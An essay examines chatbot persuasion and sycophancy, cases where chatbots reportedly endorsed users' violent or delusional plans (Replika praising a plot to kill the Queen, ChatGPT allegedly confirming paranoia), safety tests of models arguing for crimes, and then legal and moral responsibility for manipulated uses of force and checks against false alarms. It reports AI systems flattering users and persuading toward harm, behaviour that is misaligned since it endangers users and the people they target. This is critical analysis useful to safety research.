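Google DeepMind checks its Gemini models for severe risks, including harmful manipulation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) sets the danger level at a model that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. In a test with 610 people in Britain, some talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and the rest read cards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but the difference between it and the previous model was not statistically significant. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the danger level.

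Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the test was too small to show this. The odds of some changes of belief roughly doubled from one model to the next, but the margins of error were so wide that the increase was not statistically significant. They think the newer model is probably more persuasive, which goes a little beyond the data, since margins that wide are also compatible with no change. But they are right that the test gives little reassurance.

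Their own research measured whether models agree to argue for terrible things. Leading models almost always refuse to help a user commit a crime, but in 2025 many would try to persuade someone else to commit it. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted such persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, even for mass murder, though the rate dropped to about 25% when it reasoned for longer. Outside testers hired by Google had sent the model some 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and found few overtly harmful replies. The contrast suggests the result depends heavily on how a tester words the request. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that a company can train a model to refuse.

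### Agreement with the user

A chatbot may also push someone towards violence by agreeing with them, even when nobody has given it a goal. AI researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found it in five leading assistants and traced it partly to training on human approval.

OpenAI accidentally demonstrated the problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. The company admitted that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It said one cause was that the company had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

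Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a quarrel with an agreeable chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the agreeable chatbot more highly, so a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose customers.

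When a conversational AI tries to persuade a stranger, the number of claims it makes and its training matter most, and personal details about the stranger matter little. When someone is already angry or afraid, the AI's agreement with him probably matters more than either, because he supplies the argument himself. No experiment has compared these factors in that situation, which is the one most like the known cases of violence.

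### Violence after conversations with chatbots

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. That month he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion called Sarai on the app Replika. Sarai replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin, and called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise".

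Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a psychiatric hospital. The judge accepted that he had been psychotic but found that his thoughts of killing began before he became ill. Chail wanted revenge for the massacre that British troops carried out at Amritsar in 1919, and he had applied to join the Grenadier Guards to get close to the royal family. Sarai therefore did not give him the idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve when a friend would have been horrified. The court had to decide how much Chail was to blame, which did not require it to decide whether he would have stayed at home without the app.

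In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had posted videos of long conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to accept his belief that people were plotting against him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that the chatbot had confirmed his delusions and led him to see his mother as an enemy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, said it would review the claims, and said it was still training ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to real help. The conversations Soelberg made public contain no discussion of killing his mother, and the estate said OpenAI had refused to hand over the rest.

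If the allegations are true, this would be a clearer case than Chail's, because Soelberg's false belief about his mother would have been the motive. But people with paranoid delusions attacked relatives long before chatbots existed, and the complaint is one side's account. A full record of the conversations would at least show whether ChatGPT or Soelberg first raised each suspicion.

In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, two Texas families alleged that a chatbot had suggested violence to a 17-year-old. When he complained about limits on his screen time, a bot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, allegedly told him that it was not surprised when children killed their parents after years of abuse. The company declined to discuss the lawsuit but said that it had built a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which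 had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle lawsuits by families in Texas and three other states, which leaves undecided whether the chatbots caused the alleged harm.

Prosecutors have also described chatbots as encouraging crimes. In a December 2025 indictment, federal prosecutors in Pennsylvania accused Brett Dadig of stalking and threatening at least 11 women. They said he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend, and that it had encouraged him to continue the podcast on which he abused the women. An indictment is only an accusation, and a defendant has an obvious reason to say that a machine encouraged him.

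In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content and had considered telling the police, but had seen no sign of a credible or imminent plan. This suggests that the company failed to warn the police, rather than that its chatbot persuaded the attacker to kill. It also shows how hard it is for a company to tell which of its many users with violent fantasies will act on them.

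### Why so few cases say so little

Suppose that 100 million people in a country use chatbots, and that 1,000 of them kill someone in a normal year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Many of the 1,000 will have talked to a chatbot beforehand, and some of those conversations will look very damaging in court. If chatbots then cause 20 more killings, the total rises to 1,020. But a figure of about 1,000 often varies by about 30 from year to year through chance alone, so the 20 additional deaths would not be apparent in the national statistics.

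An experiment could not settle the question either. If heavy use of an agreeable chatbot doubled a person's yearly risk of committing a serious attack from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, researchers would need more than two million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, and no ethics committee would let them run the study. They can measure only milder things, such as willingness to apologise or sign a petition, and then guess how far these resemble violence.

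Case reports can both overstate and understate how much chatbots contribute to violence. Journalists and lawyers look for conversations that came before an attack, and nobody publishes the ones in which a chatbot calmed a furious person down. Investigators also miss cases when they never search the attacker's phone or when the company does not release the chat record. Several records show chatbots approving of violent or delusional ideas, so it is reasonable to believe that they have strengthened some people's intention to attack. There is no sound basis for estimating how many attacks would not have happened without a chatbot.

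### The minister and the isolated user

Chail and Soelberg both talked for weeks or months to a machine that seldom contradicted them, and both were mentally ill. A defence minister's position is normally very different. If a chatbot tells him that a neighbouring country is about to attack, he can check with his intelligence staff, and a colleague who wants his job has a reason to point out his mistake. A shift of 13 points in his opinion would often change nothing, because other people have to agree before an attack goes ahead.

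However, when a decision is close, even a small shift in opinion after a persuasive conversation could lead a president to act. The experiments do not show that a chatbot could do this, because they measured agreement with political statements, not estimates of a threat. But a minister is also short of time and may have to judge dozens of confident claims in an afternoon. The effect on him would be the same whether an ambitious aide, a foreign government or, as some researchers fear, the AI system itself had chosen what to persuade him of.

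A leader's advisers protect him only if they have not all consulted the same model on the question. Some leaders also dismiss advisers who contradict them. A president who has done this and spends his evenings with an agreeable chatbot has little more protection than an isolated user.

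## Who is responsible when the person who uses force was manipulated

A president who goes to war after months of talking to an agreeable chatbot may later say that it misled him. How far this excuses him depends on what he believed and how he came to believe it. To take a smaller case, suppose an intelligence officer wants to kill the patients in a clinic and needs a drone operator to fire the missile.

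The officer might forge a file that describes the clinic as an enemy command post. The operator makes every check his rules require, finds nothing wrong and fires on the clinic. He has done something terrible, but he is not to blame for it. A court should acquit him because he meant to hit soldiers, and it should convict the officer of the killings.

If the operator skips a compulsory look at a recent photograph that would have shown ambulances outside, he is to blame for that, though much less than the officer. His carelessness does not make the officer less guilty, because blame is not a fixed amount that people divide between them. The operator has probably not committed a war crime, which normally requires more than carelessness, but his own army could prosecute him for neglecting his duty.

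If the operator sees the ambulances, suspects that the file is a lie and fires anyway to avoid an argument, he knowingly risks the patients' lives. He is morally almost as blameworthy as someone who knew the truth. His conduct is legally reckless, but courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

Finally, the operator might believe he is using a training simulator because the officer has not told him that its controls launch a real missile. He is then an innocent agent, like a courier who thinks the bomb he is carrying is paint, and only the officer is guilty.

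Neither the operator who trusted the forged file nor the one at the simulator deserves blame. But the one who trusted the file knew he was killing people, and some philosophers think this matters a great deal.

### Justification and excuse

Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) is the best-known discussion of soldiers who fight for a bad cause because they believe it is a good one. McMahan separates justification from excuse. A person has a justification if what he did was permissible, and an excuse if it was wrong but he is not fully to blame. McMahan argues that whether a killing is permissible depends on the facts, so a soldier with false beliefs has at best an excuse. He does allow a weaker, "subjective" kind of justification for someone who does what would have been right if his reasonable beliefs had been true.

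The distinction matters most to the people under attack. In one of McMahan's examples, the authorities warn that an escaped murderer is killing everyone he meets. The murderer's identical twin, whose car has broken down, knocks at a remote house, and the resident reaches for a gun. The resident's belief is reasonable, but the twin has done nothing wrong and may defend himself. McMahan thinks the twin is even permitted to kill the resident, because the resident chose to use deadly force on a belief that could be mistaken. In another example, someone has secretly altered a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. The caller did not choose to use force, so McMahan does not hold him responsible for the threat. On this view, a guard at the clinic would have a stronger case for killing the operator who trusted the file than for killing the operator at the simulator.

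Michael Walzer defended the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may kill each other as long as they follow the rules of war. McMahan rejects this view and doubts that most deceived soldiers have a complete excuse. Both sides usually tell their soldiers that their cause is just, and at most one side can be right, so a soldier has reason to be suspicious. That is a lot to expect of an 18-year-old who cannot see the secret intelligence. David Estlund argued in 2007 that a soldier may be right to obey a mistaken order to fight if it came from a sound political process and the mistake was honest. That defence fails if the leaders doctored the evidence, but the soldier cannot know this and so still has an excuse.

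Seth Lazar objected in 2010 that McMahan's theory makes either too many people liable to attack or too few. If a slight degree of responsibility is enough, many voters and taxpayers become legitimate targets. If a high degree is required, many deceived soldiers are not legitimate targets, and hardly anyone could fight a just war. This is a serious problem for McMahan's account of who may be killed, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between justification and excuse.

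### Pereboom's manipulation argument

Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue for a broader conclusion, that nobody deserves blame if earlier causes determine everything people do. His opponents, called compatibilists, think a person can be responsible even then, provided he acts on his own reasons without compulsion.

In Pereboom's story, Professor Plum kills a man called White for selfish gain. Plum wants to do it, approves of wanting it, and would have held back if the reasons had been different enough. He therefore meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Pereboom changes only how Plum came to reason as he does. In one version, neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason selfishly just before he decides. In another, they programmed his brain at the start of his life. In a third, his community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the last, Plum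 is an ordinary man in a world where physical causes determine everything. The argument runs as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button.
2. Programming him at the start of his life instead makes no relevant difference.
3. Replacing the programming with strict training makes no relevant difference.
4. Replacing the training with ordinary causes makes no relevant difference.
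5. Therefore Plum is not responsible in an ordinary world where earlier causes determine his choice.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that in all four versions Plum's choice results from causes beyond his control. By "responsible" he means deserving blame simply for having knowingly done wrong. He still thinks society may restrain dangerous people and demand that wrongdoers explain themselves.

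Some critics look for a relevant difference between the cases, such as the fact that the neuroscientists intend Plum's choice and nature does not. Pereboom answers that Plum would seem just as innocent if a machine that had formed by chance did the same thing to him. Michael McKenna's 2008 reply is harder to answer because he accepts that the cases are alike and starts from the ordinary one, in which a man murders for money. It is not obvious that this man is free of blame, even if his choice had causes. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, it is also not obvious that Plum is free of blame when the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom responds that the button draws attention to causes that people usually overlook. A reader who was unsure about ordinary murderers therefore has no clear reason to move in either direction.

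Ordinary deception differs greatly from all of Pereboom's cases. The neuroscientists interfere with how Plum weighs his reasons, though he knows exactly what he is doing. When a forged telephone call leads a minister to bomb a warehouse, the forger has interfered with what the minister knows, and the minister still weighs his reasons in his own way. Even a compatibilist who thinks Plum guilty would excuse the minister because he was ignorant, but only for what the lie concealed. If the minister knew that families lived next door to the warehouse, he remains responsible for deciding to risk their lives.

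Years of indoctrination are more like Plum's strict training. Dominic Ongwen was about nine when the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted him, and he rose to command one of its brigades. In 2021 the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted him of 61 crimes and sentenced him to 25 years. The judges gave him a shorter sentence because of his abduction but did not accept it as a defence.

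Pereboom's argument also cannot be used to divide blame between a manipulator and his target. If the argument succeeds, the neuroscientists are not to blame any more than Plum is, since causes beyond their control shaped them too.

### Committing a crime through another person

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, a person can commit a crime "through another person", even if that person is not criminally responsible. The officer who forges the file has therefore committed a war crime himself. Similarly, if the women who attacked Kim Jong-nam believed it was a prank, the men who organised it were his killers.

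To decide whether someone committed a crime through another person, ICC judges ask whether he controlled the crime. He can control it by concealing the fact that makes the act criminal, or by running an organisation whose members reliably do what he wants. An adviser who enrages a commander into massacring prisoners lacks this control, because the commander knows what he is doing. The commander is guilty of the massacre, and the adviser may be guilty of inducing it. Ordering a crime is a separate ground of responsibility and requires authority over the person who acts. Ordering and inducing are punishable only if someone at least attempts the crime.

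These rules work less well for a state's resort to force. The crime of aggression, which means launching a war or attack that clearly violates the UN Charter, applies only to people able to control or direct a state's political or military action. A private impostor who tricked a president into invading a neighbour would probably not be covered. The president could say he honestly thought he was defending his country, so possibly neither would be guilty of aggression. The impostor might still be prosecuted under national law.

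The person who fires can plead a mistake of fact only if it removes the mental element of the crime, which for most crimes in the Statute means intent and knowledge. An operator who thinks a clinic is a command post, for example, does not intend to attack civilians. A mistake about the law rarely helps. An operator who knew the building was a clinic but believed that clinics lose their protection by treating wounded enemy soldiers would have a much weaker defence. Anger or fear is usually no defence either, because a militiaman in a rage still knows whom he is killing. A manipulated person is therefore more likely to have a defence if he was deceived about the facts than if he was provoked to anger or fear.

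Under the Rome Statute, obeying an order is a defence to a war crime only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not obviously unlawful. An order to bomb a command post looks lawful, but the Statute treats any order to commit genocide as obviously unlawful, whatever propaganda the subordinate has heard.

A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes he did not order if forces under his effective control committed them, he knew or should have known about them, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

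### Incitement and encouragement

A person who directly and publicly incites others to commit genocide, and wants it to happen, is guilty even if nobody acts. Prosecutors therefore do not have to establish how many killings a radio station caused, which researchers on Rwanda disagree about. The Statute has no similar rule for other crimes, so someone who broadcasts an appeal to massacre prisoners has not committed incitement under it if everyone ignores the appeal.

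In 2003 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted two founders of RTLM, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and a newspaper editor, Hassan Ngeze. The appeal judges overturned much of the judgment in 2007. They agreed that RTLM's broadcasts before 6 April 1994, when the genocide was about to begin, had stirred up ethnic hatred, but they found proof of direct calls for genocide only in some later broadcasts. They upheld Nahimana's conviction for incitement because he was the journalists' superior and had not stopped them. RTLM's on-air attacks on UN peacekeepers had ended after a French diplomat complained to him, which was part of the evidence that he could have stopped the journalists. The judges reduced his sentence from life to 30 years.

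The appeal judgment leaves much of a propagandist's work outside the crime of incitement to genocide. Months of false stories about Tutsi plots made listeners more likely to accept the later calls to kill, but spreading those stories was not in itself incitement. A court could still use the stories as evidence of what the later calls meant to listeners.

States can also encourage crimes that others commit. In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and the CIA supplied them with a manual on psychological operations. The manual discussed "neutralising" selected judges and officials, and proposed steering demonstrators into a clash with the authorities so that some would die and become martyrs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that by distributing the manual the United States had encouraged violations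 of humanitarian law. It did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' crimes themselves, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they were committed.

The law is even less settled when one state lies to another. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on state responsibility. They cover a state that assists, directs or coerces another, but none deals specifically with deception. If the Soviet Union knew its 1967 warning to Egypt was false, it is hard to say which of these rules it broke.

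### Lawful tricks and mistaken self-defence

Manipulating an enemy commander during a war is often lawful. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Some military manuals allow an army to issue false orders in the enemy commander's name. Most reflexive control aimed at enemy forces would therefore be legal.

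The permission does not extend to perfidy, which is killing, wounding or capturing an enemy by making him rely on a protection that the law of war provides. The standard example is a soldier who pretends to surrender and then opens fire. A ruse must also not break any other rule. Altering an enemy's database so that he bombs a school would probably not be perfidy, because he is not relying on any legal protection when he fires. It should still be a crime, because the deceiver is using the enemy's missile to attack children. The permission also does not cover tricking a country at peace into starting a war, or deceiving an army's own officers into an unlawful attack.

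A state that wrongly believes it is under attack has a weaker legal defence than a deceived soldier. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the United States said it had destroyed Iranian platforms in response to Iranian attacks on shipping. The International Court of Justice found the evidence of Iran's responsibility insufficient, and it treated the necessity of self-defence as an objective question that is not left to the state's discretion. By that standard, the supposed second Tonkin attack could not justify President Johnson's bombing of North Vietnam, even if he sincerely believed it had happened.

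Some lawyers, including Marko Milanovic, have argued that an honest and reasonable mistake might matter for states too. The strict rule gives governments a reason to check, and it leaves the loss with the state that fired instead of with its victims. But under that rule a government can also be held responsible for failing to know something that nobody could have discovered. States sometimes pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed aboard the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. A state's responsibility is separate from its leader's guilt, so a deceived president may be innocent of any crime while his country owes compensation.

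### When the false belief comes from software

Software can give an officer a false belief without anyone having lied to him. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when something goes wrong in an automated system, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, although he had little control over the system. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator shields the technology from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

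An officer with 20 seconds to approve each target is in a similar position. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler warns that operators can be blamed when they have no practical ability to intervene, while senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control.

Other writers have worried that nobody would be responsible. Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that the makers and users of a learning machine may be unable to predict or control what it does. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmers may not have foreseen the attack, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. With decision-support software, a human approves each strike, but this does little to solve the problem if that person has no means of judging the software's recommendation.

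Filler replies that any such gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. Commanders decide which systems to use, what limits to set and how much time to allow. Trusting an unexamined algorithm is ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report, and nobody should use a system in a setting where its behavior can't be predicted. Filler compares a commander to the captain of an American warship, who answers for a collision even if she was asleep. He adds that software may leave a better record of a decision than a tired officer's memory.

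This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but the captain's case only partly supports Filler's argument. The navy can remove her from command without proving that she did anything wicked, but to imprison a commander for a war crime, prosecutors must prove what he knew or intended. A rule that commanders always answer for their software can therefore settle who loses his job, but not whether anyone committed a crime.

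Developers are also responsible if they conceal a fault or sell a system for a task they know it cannot do, but they may be hard to hold legally liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many lawsuits over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about and the government did not. Because suppliers have to disclose only dangers they know about, a company that never tests how badly officers misread its confidence scores may have less to disclose.

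### The UN finding on Minab

Nobody is known to have deceived the planners of the strike on the school in Minab, so they cannot claim the excuse of the operator who trusted a forged file. The UN's fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

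Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough. In the 2003 *Galić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the ICC generally requires intent and knowledge. Joseph Orenstein concluded in Just Security that the strike might not meet the Rome Statute's standard. In a passage quoted in *Minab Revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026), he preferred Article 92 of American military law, which requires prosecutors to show only that someone had a duty and culpably neglected it.

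Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that people consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians. This inference is fair for planners who knew their records were out of date, but weaker for an officer who saw one plausible entry in a long list.

The mission called the crime an indiscriminate attack, which fits a little awkwardly with its view that the missile was aimed at the school. Rona notes in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) that lawyers normally apply this charge to attackers who do not care what they hit. The finding makes most sense if the attackers were indifferent about checking what the target was, not about where the missile landed. In September, Rona wrote in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026)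 that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

Rona, who helped to draft the ICC's definitions of crimes, thinks the strike almost certainly broke the duty to take precautions. The drafters left that duty out of the ICC's list of crimes because they thought it too vague. But Rona argues that the strike was a war crime under American law, which incorporates a 1907 rule on sparing buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. A defence lawyer would point out that the rule does not mention schools.

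The mission accused a state, but identifying a guilty individual is much harder. Rona expects those who set the policies to be more legally exposed than whoever launched the missile, who would be guilty only if he knew that his orders were unlawful. Lawfare similarly urged investigators to ask whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's dismantling of the offices that protect civilians had contributed. But command responsibility requires a crime by subordinates. Perhaps one analyst failed to correct the database, another ignored a prompt to re-check it, and a commander demanded too many targets. If each was only careless, none of them committed a war crime, and their superiors may have nothing to answer for under that rule. The organisation as a whole could still have behaved recklessly, which leaves a real responsibility gap.

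Software may have made it wider. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. The officials named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. This conflicts with earlier reports that AI was an unlikely cause, and the headline overstates the officials' account by singling out AI. Even if the officials are right, relying on the software was a human decision. Bo would treat a failure to configure such software to catch old data as a breach of the duty to take precautions.

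The United States can owe reparation even if no individual is guilty. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says that a government that violates the laws of war must compensate the victims. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission called for full compensation. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The ICC has no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Rona adds that American law sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes that caused deaths, so a future administration could bring charges, and that some other countries could prosecute suspects who travel abroad.

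If an enemy had altered the database entry to make the Americans bomb the school, he would be guilty of killing the children through the Americans. The officers who skipped the checks would still be just as careless or reckless.

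## Checks that protect a decision to use force

A check has to catch a false report while someone can still call off the attack, whereas courts and inquiries deal with it after it has led to deaths. Some of the best evidence on which checks work in time comes from false alarms of nuclear attack, when officers had only minutes to decide whether missiles were on their way.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that test software had somehow fed a simulated attack into the live display, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD had earlier asked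 for a separate computer for testing software but had not received the money.

Officers dismissed the attack because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists says this took six minutes. Chance also helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, records that Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in training four months after the false alarm, and that one seemed to be heading for the United States. If the simulated attack had appeared on the screens that day, the sensors might have seemed to confirm it.

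Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, gives a more alarming account in his memoir. The president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. This account fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better than the 1979 alarm, with which Gates and the Archive connect it. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. A failing chip was putting 2s where NORAD's messages should have had zeros, which could easily produce a figure like 2,200. In either case, Brzezinski waited for confirmation, and the other warning systems did not provide it.

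On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite falsely reported five missile launches from the United States. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above an American missile base had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' command centre, judged the alarm false, reasoning that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. According to Russia Matters, he also noted that ground radars showed no attack. This was weak evidence at first, because the satellites gave about 30 minutes' warning and the radars at most about 15, so the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes or so of a real attack.

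Petrov therefore had to rely mainly on his own judgement, and he was lucky that the clouds registered as five missiles instead of 500. But he probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, though people often say he did. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) says that at least three higher levels of command would also have assessed the alarm. The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch missiles on a warning alone. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a procedure in which leaders who believed an alarm would first issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to send a launch order, and then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Chatham House, a London think tank, says that Petrov's report calmed a situation that could have led to the preliminary command, which seems a fairer description of what he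 achieved.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a research rocket off Norway that looked like the start of an American attack. The Arms Control Association reports that President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system in response. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. The alarm ended because the crews kept tracking the rocket and saw it was not heading for Russia. If Russia still followed the Soviet procedure, Yeltsin had not yet issued even the preliminary command. He also had little reason to expect an American attack that winter, whereas Soviet leaders had feared one in 1983.

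All these alarms were accidents, which are often easier to recognise than deceptions. In June 1980, the faulty chip caused command posts to display different numbers of missiles, and the numbers changed at random, which helped officers see that something was wrong. A deceiver would have shown everyone the same plausible attack, and would have shown Petrov hundreds of missiles. Checking the warning against sensors the deceiver did not control could still have exposed the deception.

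### What a second source is worth

Suppose that one in every 10,000 events examined by a warning centre is a real attack, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks but also raises an alarm for 1% of harmless events. In a million events there are 100 attacks, and the sensor detects 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

A second sensor that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. When both sensors raise the alarm, the chance of a real attack is about one half.

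American warning officers try to get this independence by using two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars detect the missile itself, so a sunlit cloud should fool only the satellites. But if one actor feeds both sensors, the second adds no evidence, and the chance that the attack is real stays at 1%. Even if only a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second, the chance rises to just 8%.

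| What raises the alarm | Chance it is real if 1 alert in 10,000 is an attack | Chance it is real if 1 alert in 100 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors | 50% | 99% |
| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 8% | 90% |
| Two sensors fed by one actor | 1% | 50% |

The right-hand column might represent a crisis, when an attack is more likely even before the alarm, so the same alarm should be believed more. A manipulator can exploit this by making a threatening telephone call the day before faking a radar signal.

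The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, but the real figure may be even lower. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater report, American command posts held 3,850 conferences to assess warning data. Of these, 147 concerned possible threats to North America. Officers called a more senior conference four times, and none of the alarms was caused by an attack.

After the June 1980 alarms, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to raise their alert level or move forces unless data directly from the sensors confirmed the threat, according to a military history published by the National Security Archive. The researcher Bruce Blair later wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but no longer triggered alerts. This is some of the better evidence that a procedural check can work, but it is still weak because NORAD changed its equipment at about the same time and there had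 been only a few such alerts before.

### Checking the sender and the data

Someone who receives a threat by telephone can hang up and ring back on a number they already had. The call will reach the real minister's office, however well an impostor imitated the minister's voice. NORAD checked its machines' warnings in a similar way. Its director immediately contacted the sensor sites after a detection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. When missiles appeared on bomber command's screens on 3 June 1980, staff there rang NORAD, which had seen none.

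Calling back fails if nobody answers, as Condoleezza Rice found in 2008, or if the person who answers believes the same falsehood. It can also backfire. India's attempt to verify a hoax call that year may have made the next hoax more believable.

A hotline between governments lets a leader ask about a suspicious launch or explain one by his own side. The leader who answers knows who is calling, but still has to judge whether the caller is telling the truth. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government took almost three weeks to reply and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". A faster line would not have made the two sides trust each other. There is no good estimate of how many wars hotlines have prevented, because it is hard to know which crises would have ended in war without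 a call.

Records of where data came from and when someone last reviewed it can show that three reports share one source, like the warnings Nasser received in 1967, or that nobody has reviewed a target for ten years. They cannot expose a source who lies. Even a perfect record of Curveball's claims about Iraqi weapons would have shown only that they came from him. People can also ignore what the records show, as American officers reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab. Software that withheld an outdated target until a named officer had checked it would be harder to ignore, though the officer might approve the target without looking.

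Before June 1980, NORAD's staff could not see what their own computers were sending to other command posts. Besides keeping records, NORAD added a display of these messages and programs that traced each one from start to finish. It also changed the messages it used to test the lines. These had been attack warnings with the number of missiles set to zero, so one bad chip could turn a test into a false warning of attack. NORAD replaced them with ordinary test messages and spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software. Changes like these remove a way for an error to become a warning, so they depend less on staff being alert.

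### People who can object

A two-person rule requires at least two people to agree before anyone can act. It stops a lone traitor and forces an impostor to deceive more than one person. Podvig believes that a Soviet preliminary command required a conference call that included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. But if all of them had relied on the same false warning, their agreement would have added no protection. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but that standard did not cover a launch that the leaders had authorised by mistake.

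Separating the people who judge the evidence from those who respond to it may help more. Hart and Goldwater recommended that one command should continue to decide whether the country was under attack and another should manage the response. This makes it harder for an officer who wants to strike to interpret the data in a way that justifies a strike. They found no one who disagreed with the idea, but almost no formal study of it.

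Even a well-placed sceptic needs protection. Petrov's superiors first praised him and, by his account, promised him a reward. They later reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post, RFE/RL reports. Petrov believed that investigators wanted to blame him for flaws in a system that the military had rushed into service. Another officer who saw this treatment might have passed on the next alarm without comment. Similarly, the two CIA analysts lost their positions after questioning Curveball.

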